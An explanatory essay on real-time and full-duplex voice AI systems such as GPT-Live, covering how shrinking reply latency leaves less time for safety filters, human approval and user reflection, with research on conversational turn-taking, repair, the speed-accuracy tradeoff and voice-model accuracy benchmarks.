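# Real-time conversation with AI and the time it takes away from review and deliberation

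## What is real-time conversation with an AI, and which checks used to fit into the pause?

In a real-time conversation with an AI, the system replies within about a second or speaks while the user is still speaking. Most people encounter this as a chatbot's voice mode. Businesses also use it to take restaurant bookings, answer support calls and coach language learners. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the July launch post for the voice models now in ChatGPT, reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to the chatbot through "features like Voice and Dictation". Dictation only turns speech into typed text, so the number of people who hold spoken conversations is lower, and the post doesn't give it separately.

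Engineers measure the pace of a real-time conversation with an AI by its latency, the time between the end of an input and the start of the reply. They treat latency as a defect, and it is one for a caller waiting on the line, but the pauses before and after an answer also left time for checking.

### Three checks in a written exchange

Suppose someone types a question about taking two medicines together. After the system composes an answer, there is time before it appears for a filter, a separate program that checks the finished answer and either blocks it or lets it through. Having the whole answer helps because a paragraph that names a dangerous dose may be there to warn against it, and the warning may come in the last sentence.

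A person can do the same job. In this arrangement, usually called a human in the loop, someone must approve an output or action before it takes effect. Consumer chat doesn't work this way, because no company could employ enough people to read every answer first, but office work often does. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company added a plugin that lets ChatGPT draft replies to customers' support tickets in Zendesk, a help-desk program. A support worker can read the draft before the customer sees it.

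The user's own thought is another check. A written answer stays on the screen, so the user can reread it, ring a pharmacist, or leave the matter until tomorrow. Lists of safeguards tend to omit this check, possibly because nobody had to build it.

All of these checks require time between when the answer is produced and when it has an effect. The filter and the approver need that time before the answer is delivered, and the user needs it between reading or hearing the answer and acting on it.

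### From streamed text to overlapping speech

Text chat lost part of the pause before voice chat did. Chatbots commonly stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them, so users have read part of an answer before the model finishes it. A filter that needs the finished answer therefore runs too late to keep users from seeing the opening lines. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6, which can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools and add further findings as they come. Streamed text has no single typical latency, since ChatGPT users choose how long the model reasons, on a scale from Instant to Extra High. Users can still check an answer almost as well as before, because the text remains there to reread.

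The first voice products added speech to text chat. In a cascaded voice system, one model turns speech into text, a second turns the text into a reply, and a third turns the reply into speech. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this. Each model waited for the one before it, so the delays added up, and the transcript dropped the speaker's tone and pacing. OpenAI now describes the result as slow and stilted, with long pauses, but doesn't say how long they were. The design was convenient for checking because the reply existed as text before it was spoken. If the system held the reply until it was complete, the filter from written chat could be used unchanged between the second model and the third.

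Speech-to-speech models removed that step. A single model takes in audio and produces audio, which saves time and keeps the tone of voice. ChatGPT's version was Advanced Voice Mode. *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (Bonifacic, 2026) dates it to the summer of 2024. When its successor arrived, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that Advanced Voice Mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model. It still worked in turns, so it had to wait for the user to stop talking before it could respond.

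Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, as two people on a telephone can, so they have no fixed turns. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, was an early example in 2024, and Nvidia released PersonaPlex, which is built on Moshi, in January 2026, according to the newsletter article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. In May 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines previewed a larger model of this kind, TML-Interaction-Small. It works in slices of 200 milliseconds, taking in input and generating output of that length in each slice, so the output can begin before the input ends.

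Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, the post that introduced it, compares its latency with that of turn-based rivals on FD-bench, a benchmark of conversational timing:

| Model and reasoning setting | How it handles turns | Latency in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | full-duplex | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | turn-based | 0.57 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | turn-based | 0.59 |
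| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | turn-based | 0.94 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal | turn-based | 1.18 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, extra high | turn-based | 1.63 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | turn-based | 2.14 |

The gap between the full-duplex model and the quickest turn-based one is 0.17 seconds, less than the delay added by switching the same Gemini model from minimal to high reasoning. Full-duplex operation therefore matters less because it shortens the wait than because it may remove the pause between the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Every turn-based system has that pause, however fast it is, and a designer could lengthen it to make room for a check.

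### GPT-Live and its audio path

OpenAI's GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default voice in July 2026, is the full-duplex system with the largest audience. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, its engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that they removed the turn detector, a tiny model that earlier systems used to guess from the incoming sound whether the user had finished. The detector cut the user off if it guessed too early and made the reply feel sluggish if it guessed too late. The large model could not start work until the detector had decided, and the detector relied mostly on silence, so a pause for thought or some background noise could pass for the end of a turn.

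In GPT-Live, the voice model itself decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or call a tool. Audio travels between the user's device and the model on a fast path that carries nothing else. The engineers rewrote the software on this path so that frames, the small slices in which audio travels, arrive more evenly. By their measure, the new system's 95th percentile matches the old system's median, so roughly 19 frames in 20 now do as well as only half did before. When packets arrive late, the transport software stretches the audio slightly to cover the gap, then plays it a little faster to catch up.

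Slower tasks run outside the live conversation. The voice model passes hard questions to a stronger model and keeps talking in the meantime, which is known as delegation. Tool use and saving the conversation also run separately. When a long conversation nears the limit of how much text and sound the model can hold, the system prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened history while the first copy keeps talking, then switches over without a gap.

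A slow tool or an overloaded server can therefore delay its own result but not the speech, which is the purpose of the separation. Uberti and Malkani do not state that a check placed among the slower work cannot delay the speech either. It can only act on speech already on its way to the listener. GPT-Live does have safety checks that run during the conversation, which OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes.

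The system still divides conversation into turns because ChatGPT's display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety infrastructure need separate messages. A server reconstructs these messages from the continuous audio, using partial transcripts and timing to work out who has the floor. It treats the newest message as provisional, since the wording, timing and even the speaker can change as more speech comes in. An "mm hmm" from the assistant should usually not count as a message, but a real interjection often should. The server finalizes a message only after one speaker has held the floor long enough. Uberti and Malkani present this as a tradeoff between freshness and certainty. Finalizing too early fragments the record, while waiting too long delays every feature that depends on the transcript. This includes any safety tool that needs a finalized message, so the listener has probably heard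 at least part of the message before the tool receives it.

OpenAI has published much less about how quickly GPT-Live answers. It disclosed no latency measurements at launch, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* pointed out, and the engineers' post mentions only "sub-second responsiveness". The system has still spread quickly. It reached ChatGPT on July 8, 2026 in two sizes, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free ones. On September 10, OpenAI opened the larger model to outside developers at five cents a minute, with support for telephone lines (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Developers who want explicit turns can use the model's turn detection. OpenAI released an update, GPT-Live-1.1, on October 15, along with a small version called Quip.

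Its most prominent rival, Google's Gemini 4 Live, is newer still. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced both models on December 2 and listed faster audio first among the improvements. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) reports that responses come more than three times faster than before. The previous model, Gemini 3.8 Live, had come out only in September.

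### What the faster exchange gives back

A full-duplex model shortens the pause after a user finishes speaking, but it can give users more room to pause mid-thought than older systems did. The turn detector in those systems handled pauses badly and interrupted people who stopped to think. According to OpenAI, the language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think before the tutor responded and cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. Users can also tell the new ChatGPT Voice to slow down, or to stay quiet and listen.

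Thinking Machines makes the bolder claim that slow, turn-based interfaces push people out of the work. A turn-based model perceives nothing new while it generates, so the user can only wait for the result and then object, like colleagues trying to settle a serious disagreement by email. A model that listens while it talks lets the user interrupt as soon as it says something wrong.

This seems right about joint work, where the user knows the subject and can spot the mistake. Someone dictating a plan for their own kitchen will notice at once when the assistant gets a wall wrong. But interrupting differs from approving, because the user can interrupt only after hearing something and has to recognise the error while the voice is still going. The person asking about two medicines asked because they did not know the answer, so they have little basis for interrupting.

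### Words and actions

Voice systems can now take actions as well as talk. Since September 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes, people have been able to speak to ChatGPT's Work mode and have it write documents, use connected apps or operate a web browser. Speed affects the system's words and actions very differently.

Words take effect as soon as someone hears them, and a later correction cannot make the listener unhear them. An action such as a payment can be delayed without holding up the conversation. The assistant can say that the booking is ready and talk about something else until the user approves the payment. ChatGPT already works this way in places. The Work browser asks for confirmation before it completes a reservation or a payment, and the plugin for Apple Messages by default asks the user to approve both the text and the recipients before it sends anything. When a user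 ends a voice call in Work, an unfinished task can continue in text, where there is time to read.

People tolerate delay in actions more than in speech. Nobody minds if a payment goes through ten seconds later, but ten seconds of silence in the middle of a spoken answer sounds like a dropped call. Actions are not necessarily easier to undo, since a payment to the wrong account can do more lasting harm than a wrong sentence.

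Whether an action waits for approval depends on which actions someone has decided should require it. Since September, ChatGPT's default for new connections to a user's health data has been to allow low-risk actions without asking. It can consult the data freely, but it still needs permission to email a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's explanation was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. People will give up an approval step that bothers them, even when the technology leaves room for it.

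A short code sample in OpenAI's September post connects GPT-Live-1 to Codex, the company's coding agent, so that a developer can ask questions about a software project out loud. The sample gives Codex read-only access and sets its approval policy to "never". That is sensible for actions, since an agent that cannot change files does little that needs permission. But no approval step covers Codex's answer, which goes back to the voice model as two short sentences to speak.

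Speech and action can be hard to separate. Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 in a service that answers restaurants' phones and takes reservations and food orders. A manager could approve the entry in the restaurant's booking system later, but if the voice has already told the caller that they have a table for eight o'clock, refusing the entry means breaking the restaurant's promise. Advice is even harder to check before someone acts on it. If a voice assistant wrongly tells someone that their two medicines are safe together, that person can take them without going through any confirmation screen.

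## Why does conversation leave so little time before a reply?

In ordinary talk, whoever starts first usually gets the turn, and a late reply tends to sound reluctant. Because of these pressures, which are much older than voice assistants, people commonly answer one another in about a fifth of a second, and a voice system that takes two seconds can seem slow.

### How people know when to start

Conversation analysts study recordings of everyday talk to work out the rules that speakers follow without noticing. Most later work on turn-taking builds on the account in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974). Unlike in a debate, nobody fixes the order and length of turns in a conversation beforehand, yet one person talks at a time for nearly all of it.

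Speakers build turns out of units, which can be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. A listener who has heard the start of a unit can usually tell roughly what it will take to finish it. Someone who hears "If it rains tomorrow" knows that another clause has to follow. Analysts call this forecasting projection. The end of each unit is a point where another speaker may take over, and the same rules apply, in order, at every such point:

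1. If the current speaker has chosen the next one, for instance by asking that person a question, the chosen person has the right and the duty to speak.
2. If the current speaker has chosen nobody, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on until the end of the next unit.

Because the turn goes to whoever starts first, people have a reason to start as early as they can. Even when only two people are talking, a listener who hesitates may find that the other has resumed. Some listeners start too early. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) cites a listener who took "biscuits" for the end of a turn and came in just as the speaker added "and cheese".

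### A gap of a fifth of a second

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) timed the gaps between turns in ten languages, including Japanese, English, Danish and the languages of small indigenous communities, such as Tzeltal in Mexico. They filmed informal conversations and measured how long people took to answer yes/no questions, which call for a reply at a definite moment. Japanese speakers took 7 milliseconds on average, English speakers 236 and Danish speakers 468. The other seven languages fell in between, and every average was within a quarter of a second of the overall mean. Stivers and colleagues believe that ethnographers have described some cultures' conversational styles as dramatically different because people are sensitive to even these small differences.

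Researchers usually quote a typical gap of 200 milliseconds, but many replies take longer. The coders in the ten-language study counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer, which shortens the measured gap. Levinson and Torreira list three other averages for English, all between 410 and 480 milliseconds. In recordings of Dutch, English and Swedish, 70 to 82% of all speaker changes came within half a second.

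### Planning while the other person talks

People need longer than that to prepare what they say. Psychologists measure the preparation by showing someone a picture and timing how long it takes until the person starts to describe it. Levinson and Torreira collected the results:

| What the person has to say | Time before speech begins |
|---|---|
| One word | about 600 ms |
| Two nouns | 740–800 ms |
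| Three words | about 900 ms |
| A sentence about a simple scene | about 1,500 ms |

Choosing what to say and finding the word take about 250 of the 600 milliseconds needed to produce a single word. Assembling its sounds and preparing to pronounce them take the other 350. Most of these experiments let people practise with the pictures and words first, so an unrehearsed remark may well take longer.

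People also can't wait for silence before choosing a reply. Consonants such as *p* and *t* contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between two replies that are already prepared takes about 350 more. Most people would have answered before those 550 milliseconds had passed. Turn detectors in older voice systems also waited for silence, which slowed them.

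People reply faster because they prepare the reply while the other person is still talking. Meyer's *Timing in Conversation* (2023) reviews a test of this by Bögels, Magyari and Levinson, who asked people quiz questions, such as which film character is also called 007. Some questions gave the decisive clue early and others gave it at the end. People answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early. Brain recordings showed signs of speech production within half a second of the answer becoming available.

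Meyer describes planning a reply before the other person finishes as taking a risk, because the listener has heard only part of the turn and must time the reply by predicting when the turn will end. Planning speech while listening is also slower and more error-prone than planning it in silence. People don't always start as early as they could. In an experiment by Sjerps and Meyer, participants described four objects after a partner had described four others. They usually began planning only when the partner was about to name the last object, perhaps to avoid holding a finished sentence in memory.

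People in conversation have little time between working out a reply and saying it. They may catch an occasional slip, but they rarely compose a whole answer and review it before speaking. A voice system that ran every finished answer through a filter before speaking would be more careful than people in this respect. When a mistake would be serious, people tend to switch to something slower, such as putting an offer in writing or saying they will check and call back.

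### What a late reply suggests

Anyone can stop to think before answering, but the other person may read something into the silence. In a phone call that Levinson and Torreira quote, the caller asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday. After two seconds without a reply, the caller answers the question, saying "Probably not."

Some evidence already suggested that a "no" comes later than a "yes". In the ten-language study, answers that affirmed the question came after about 75 milliseconds on average, and answers that denied it after about 400. A few very slow answers could produce such a difference in averages, so Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, looked at the whole spread of timings. They studied 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations and the like from recorded phone calls. Of these, 123 were acceptances, and the other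 72 were either refusals or replies that contained no acceptance.

A quarter of the refusals began more than about 700 milliseconds after the invitation or request, compared with 8.9% of the acceptances. So about 18 of the 29 late replies, or 62%, were refusals, while refusals made up 37% of all replies. A long gap therefore makes a refusal more likely, but far from certain. Shorter gaps are poor evidence of refusal, since both refusals and acceptances most often began after about 250 milliseconds. Flat refusals were the quickest replies, and a third of them began before the other person had finished speaking. Delay was more closely linked to hedging than to refusal. An acceptance with conditions typically took about half a second, compared with a little over a quarter of a second for a plain one.

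Listeners draw conclusions from the delay before a reply, even when the words are clear. Kendrick and Torreira describe an experiment by Roberts, Francis and Morgan in which people heard simulated phone calls. One speaker asked for a favour, such as a lift, and the other agreed. The experimenters set the gap before the "Sure!" at 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the gap, the less willing the person agreeing seemed.

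Quick replies make speakers seem more connected. Dartmouth's *When People 'Click,' They Respond Faster to Each Other* (2022) describes three studies by the psychologist Emma Templeton and her colleagues. In the first, 66 people each held ten conversations with different partners, then watched the videos and rated how connected they had felt from moment to moment. Faster replies went with stronger feelings of connection. The same was true when participants talked with close friends. Both results could mean that people who get on well reply faster, so in the third study the researchers changed only the gaps between replies in recordings. Outside listeners judged the speakers to be more connected when the replies came faster.

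In an interview with PsyPost (2022), Templeton doubted that people could fake this speed, because replying quickly requires understanding where the other person is heading. That seems plausible for people, but engineers can make a voice model faster with better hardware or a smaller model, and the faster version may understand no more than before, or even less. People used to treating speed as a sign of attention may then think a fast assistant understands more than it does. This is conjecture, because the studies used recordings of people talking to people.

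A long silence doesn't always harm a conversation. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, examined gaps of more than two seconds between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. Strangers felt less connected as they entered a long gap, and less connected still afterwards. Friends had more of these gaps and felt more connected as they entered one. Their gaps also contained more laughter and led less often to a change of subject. It is hard to say whether a voice assistant counts as a stranger or a friend, and the answer probably differs between a restaurant's booking line and a companion that someone talks to every evening.

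### How long people will wait for a machine

People tolerate much longer gaps before a reply from machines than from each other. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had participants talk freely in virtual reality with nine characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays worsened participants' impressions of both the characters and their speed, and participants found delays beyond 4 seconds the hardest to tolerate. The system could not reply faster than 1.5 seconds, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have preferred a reply at human speed. According to earlier work they review, people prefer text chatbots to reply after a short delay rather than instantly, because the delay seems more realistic.

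A field study with a conversational robot, *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* (2026), tested shorter delays. When the robot's software predicted the end of the user's turn, the robot began to speak after 2.2 seconds on average. Opening with a filler reduced this to 0.68 seconds, and opening with a short phrase suited to the context reduced it to 0.92 seconds. The questionnaires showed no detectable benefit from the faster start, but there were only 30 for each version, and the researchers warn against concluding that users didn't care.

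*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes voice agents for health care, states that when replies are slow, people find the system sluggish, interrupt it more, or disengage. The agents' developers set a target for the whole delay and divide it among the components, such as turn detection, transcription, the language model and speech generation. A safety check that has to finish before the speech starts leaves less time for the other components. The developers also concentrate on the slowest few replies in every hundred, so a filter that was usually quick but occasionally slow could still miss their target.

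Current speech models are still slower than people. In the recordings used for the benchmark *SPEARBench* (2026), people took 742 milliseconds on average to answer questions, while the models took between 959 and 2,724. The models also came across as less focused, and the researchers suggest that this may be connected with the delays. Most full-duplex models took longer to answer than turn-based ones, the opposite of the result in Thinking Machines' comparison, so a full-duplex design alone does not guarantee a quick answer.

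Replying too soon also causes problems. In the same benchmark, GPT-realtime-2 interrupted the speaker in 23.6% of samples, though most models never did. Several people who talked to a virtual counsellor in *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) complained that it answered before they had finished. Someone who pauses in such a conversation may be deciding how much to disclose. *Hear You in Silence* (2026), a paper on pacing in conversational agents, cites evidence that people can take an agent's silence for thoughtful deliberation, depending on the context. Older adults may prefer slower replies, according to research summarised in *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, a study of chatbots.

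People also answer AI more slowly than they answer each other. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), language learners took 0.61 seconds to start speaking after an AI and 0.32 seconds after a human partner. The researchers think this is because the AI's turns were longer and packed with more information.

The case for requiring machines to reply within 200 milliseconds is therefore weak. Users clearly mind waits of several seconds, but none of these experiments compared a reply at human speed with one that came a second later. That extra second might be all the time available for a short check.

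### Fixing mistakes after they are out

People rarely review their words before speaking, so they make mistakes and have ways of dealing with them afterwards, which analysts call repair. The most familiar is self-correction, as when someone says "Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday". *Repair* (2018), a paper on the links between repair and cognition, recounts that early researchers wanted to explain why speakers seemed to start repairs so much more often than their listeners did.

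Listeners start repairs too, by asking for clarification. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, counted these requests in 48.5 hours of conversation among families and friends, in 12 languages from five continents. They found 2,053, or one every 1.4 minutes. Nearly all took one of three forms, which all the languages shared:

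| Form of request | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Huh?" | The speaker repeats the remark |
| Question about one part | "Who?" | The speaker repeats or clarifies that part |
| Guess to be confirmed | "She had a boy?" | The speaker confirms it |

People made the most specific request they could. They used the less specific "Huh?" mainly when noise, overlapping speech or another activity had interfered. The request and the response together took only about as long as the remark they fixed.

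People also repair problems in conversation quickly, because they prefer to raise a problem directly after the turn that caused it, as Sacks and colleagues observed. They get frequent chances to do so. In 38 hours of English phone calls, Levinson and Torreira found that a stretch of speech between pauses averaged 1.7 seconds. A voice assistant that talks for half a minute gives the listener fewer natural openings, and a listener who doesn't want to wait has to interrupt.

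People seldom interrupt each other to object. Overlapping speech made up only 3.8% of those phone recordings, and when Levinson and Torreira examined 200 of the overlaps, 73% involved a "yeah", an "mm hm" or another brief sign of attention or agreement. Interrupting is also rude. People may feel freer to interrupt a machine, and a full-duplex model can detect their speech when they do.

Repair is less dependable in written exchanges than in speech. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people on the discussion site often start repairs that nobody completes. Writers have more time to check a message before they send it, but a reader who asks what it meant may never get an answer. Speakers have hardly any time to check what they say, but they are still there if the listener needs to ask what they meant.

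### When the listener does not know that the answer is wrong

Clarification requests deal with trouble in hearing or understanding, so a listener who hears and understands a wrong answer has no reason to make one. In the earlier example, a voice assistant wrongly tells a person that two medicines are safe together. If the person says "Huh?", the assistant repeats the mistake. If they ask "Which two?", it names the medicines, and if they ask "So I can take both tonight?", it says yes. Each of these repairs succeeds because the person now understands what the assistant meant, but the answer is still wrong, and the person may trust it more after asking.

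Dingemanse and colleagues could count only the problems that someone noticed. When a listener accepts a false statement, the conversation continues without a request, so the rate of one request every 1.4 minutes doesn't show what share of mistakes people catch.

Repair is much better at catching a system's misunderstandings of its user, because users know what they meant. If a caller asks for a table for two at eight and the system confirms a table for eight at two, the caller will probably object. This works only if the system repeats the details, since "You're all booked" would give the caller nothing to correct. The person with the two medicines could likewise catch a misheard drug name if the assistant said it aloud, but might still not know whether the drugs interact.

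A listener who has read a warning in the leaflet, or noticed that the assistant said something different a minute ago, can challenge the answer, for example by saying "But the leaflet says not to". This gives the system a reason to reconsider but, like interrupting, takes some knowledge of the subject. If the listener has no reason to doubt the answer, only self-correction is left, so the system, or a check attached to it, has to find and correct the mistake before the person hangs up and takes the tablets.

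## What does a faster answer cost in accuracy?

An extra second before a reply is worth having only if the system makes fewer mistakes with it. Decisions made with less time or less evidence are usually wrong more often. Psychologists call this pattern the speed-accuracy tradeoff, and they have studied the link between time and accuracy for more than a century.

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) dates the first experiment on choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. Their accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time they took. Later researchers found the tradeoff between speed and accuracy in monkeys, bumblebees and ants looking for a nest. In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (2026), 32 rats watched lights flash at two ports and could choose one whenever they liked.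 The port more likely to flash held a reward. Over more than 514,000 trials, most of the rats chose correctly more often when they waited for more flashes.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The usual explanation of the tradeoff grew out of statistical work on problems such as quality control. Abraham Wald and Alan Turing separately showed the value of collecting evidence piece by piece and stopping as soon as there is enough.

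Suppose an inspector knows that 10% of the parts in a good batch are defective and 30% in a bad one, and thinks a new batch is equally likely to be either. Each defective part triples the odds that the batch is bad, and each sound part cuts those odds by two ninths. The inspector plans to stop when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict to about 5%. Three defective parts in a row are then enough to reject the batch, but accepting it takes 12 sound ones in a row. An inspector in a hurry could stop at 3 to 1, but then a single defective part would be enough to reject the batch, and up to a quarter of the verdicts would be wrong.

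Wald called this procedure the sequential probability ratio test. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (Zhang, 2012) explains that, for a given error rate, no other method reaches a decision faster on average. A safety filter that reads an answer while the model is producing it has to make the same choice as the inspector after every word.

Psychologists turned the test into a model of quick human judgments, the drift-diffusion model. Here the evidence arrives continuously and a running total, X, keeps track of it. The total starts at zero, halfway between an upper bound at +a, which stands for the right answer, and a lower bound at −a, which stands for the wrong one. In each tiny interval dt, it changes by

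dX = v dt + s dW

The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up. The last term adds random noise of size s. When the total touches a bound, the person gives the corresponding answer. Noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong bound, and this happens more often when the bounds are close together. Two formulas follow:

Error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

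The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. *Action observation*, a study of how people perceive what others are doing, fits curves of the same form to its participants' accuracy and response times. With v and s both set to 1, the formulas give the middle two columns of this table:

| Bound a | Wrong answers | Mean decision time | Wrong answers with a fixed deadline at that time |
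|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 s | 32% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 s | 19% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 1.36 s | 12% |

Raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 adds about half a second and prevents 15 wrong answers in every hundred. The next step adds slightly more time than the first but prevents only 7.

The last column describes someone who must answer at a set time, regardless of the evidence so far. At time T the total evidence has a normal distribution with mean vT and variance s²T, and the answer is wrong if the total is below zero. A person with a deadline of 1.36 seconds makes more than twice as many mistakes as one who takes 1.36 seconds on average, because the second person can answer easy questions quickly and use the time saved on hard ones. A voice system with a strict latency target is closer to the person with the deadline.

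In *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*, a simulated decision-maker with a drift of 0.7 and bounds two units apart was right 80% of the time, as the error formula predicts. But the same study found that this basic version of the model fits neither human nor rat data. Researchers usually address this by letting the drift or the starting point vary from one decision to the next.

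Moving the bounds trades accuracy for speed, but stronger evidence improves both, as *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* notes for easier tasks. If v rises from 1 to 2 while a stays at 1, the error rate falls from 12% to 2% and the mean time from 0.76 to 0.48 seconds. The tradeoff therefore applies to one decision-maker at different settings, and a quick system needn't be less accurate than a different, slower one. Heitz, drawing on Wayne Wickelgren's 1977 review, warns that comparing groups at a single setting confuses differences in ability with differences in caution. Comparisons between voice models and text models have the same problem.

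### When more time stops helping

In the worked example, accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as the bounds move apart. In practice, it often levels off below 100%. Zhang describes two versions of the model that produce this. In one, earlier evidence fades as new evidence comes in, so the total never grows beyond a certain point. In the other, some questions offer better evidence than others. If half the questions have a drift of 1 and the other half offer no evidence, a quarter of the answers will be wrong even with unlimited time, because the person has to guess on the questions without evidence and gets half of those wrong.

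More time can make errors more likely if the evidence points toward the wrong answer. With v at −1, raising the bound from 1 to 1.5 increases the error rate from 88% to 95%. A voice assistant that has learned something false about two medicines may have this problem. Reasoning longer from the false premise won't help, but looking up the medicines might.

When more time does improve accuracy, how much to take depends on how serious a mistake would be. A voice assistant can reasonably answer a question about a song title on weaker evidence than one about a drug dose. According to Heitz, when the quality of the evidence is steady, a single bound (the amount of evidence required before answering) yields the most reward per unit of time, and people come close to finding it.

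### What a 2025 test found

A rat watching lights gets more evidence the longer it watches, whereas a language model has all the evidence it will get once the user has finished a question, unless it searches for more. Extra time helps mainly by letting the model try a line of reasoning, find a contradiction and try another. The formulas therefore can't predict how often a voice model will be wrong, although a voice model, like the rat, has to commit to an answer early.

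Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* that a text model can discard several attempts before it shows an answer, whereas a speech model has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what the listener has heard. To measure the effect on accuracy, they built a benchmark called VERA from 2,931 questions in existing text benchmarks, including 115 problems from a mathematics competition and 1,000 short factual questions. They rewrote the questions to make sense aloud, turned them into speech and put them to 12 voice systems. Text models answered the same questions in writing.

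These results, in per cent except for the last column, describe models from September 2025:

| System | Maths | Short facts | Average of five subjects | Seconds to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text, high effort | 63.5 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| GPT-5, text, low effort | 74.8 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
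| Gemini 2.5 Flash, voice | 3.5 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 0.9 |
| Moshi, voice | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

GPT-5 solved 86 of the 115 maths problems and GPT-realtime solved 7. No voice system that responded within a second and a half averaged above 11%. When GPT-realtime and the Gemini voice model failed, they were less likely than the other systems to go off topic or stop without a final answer. They more often gave a complete, fluent answer that was wrong, which a listener would find hard to notice.

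Much of the gap probably comes from comparing a strong model with a weak one, rather than from speech. GPT-4o, an older model, solved only 12 of the maths problems in writing, which is much closer to GPT-realtime's 7 than to GPT-5's 86. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose the most accurate text models for comparison, and they describe the work as a diagnosis of existing systems. Such a diagnosis can't isolate the effect of speech.

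Waiting time alone doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-5 at low effort began its answers less than two seconds later than GPT-realtime. At high effort it took 36 seconds and did worse on maths, though better on average. The thinking mode in Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, raised its response time from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, while its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%.

Some apparent reasoning errors may come from trouble keeping track of names. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared spoken and written versions of the same puzzles in two open models. Both models dropped to chance level on one type of spoken puzzle, in which several people say who is lying and who is telling the truth. Without those puzzles, one model did slightly better with speech than with text, and the gap between the other's speech and text scores shrank from 13.1 to 3.9 percentage points.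 Instructing the models to list the people first raised their scores on the spoken puzzles by 16 and 24 points, but making a list delays the answer in a live conversation.

### Where voice models stand now

Voice models have improved enormously since VERA. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores them on reasoning questions adapted from a hard text benchmark and read aloud. When it introduced this test in *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, GPT-4o had a marked "speech reasoning gap" between its written and spoken results. The company's current *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* includes these models:

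| Model and setting | Reasoning questions right | Seconds to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 98.3% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% | 2.99 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium | 90.1% | 1.34 |
| GPT Realtime, August 2025 | 83.3% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 71.3% | 0.96 |

The two settings of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live follow the tradeoff closely. The slower one takes two seconds longer to produce its first sound and scores 25 points higher. Gemini 4 Live starts sooner and scores higher than both, as one would expect in the drift-diffusion model from a decision-maker with a higher drift. A company may therefore get faster replies without losing accuracy by choosing a newer model, but setting a particular model to reply faster often still makes it less accurate.

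OpenAI's realtime model from August 2025 scores 83% here, and it is probably the one that solved 7 of VERA's 115 maths problems. These questions must be much easier, so a score of 98% doesn't show that speech has caught up with text on hard problems. The time to first audio can also mislead. GPT-Realtime-2 scores 72% on its minimal setting and 97% on its high setting, yet its first sound comes only 0.02 seconds later on high. It may start speaking before it has finished reasoning, so the first sound may not be part of the answer.

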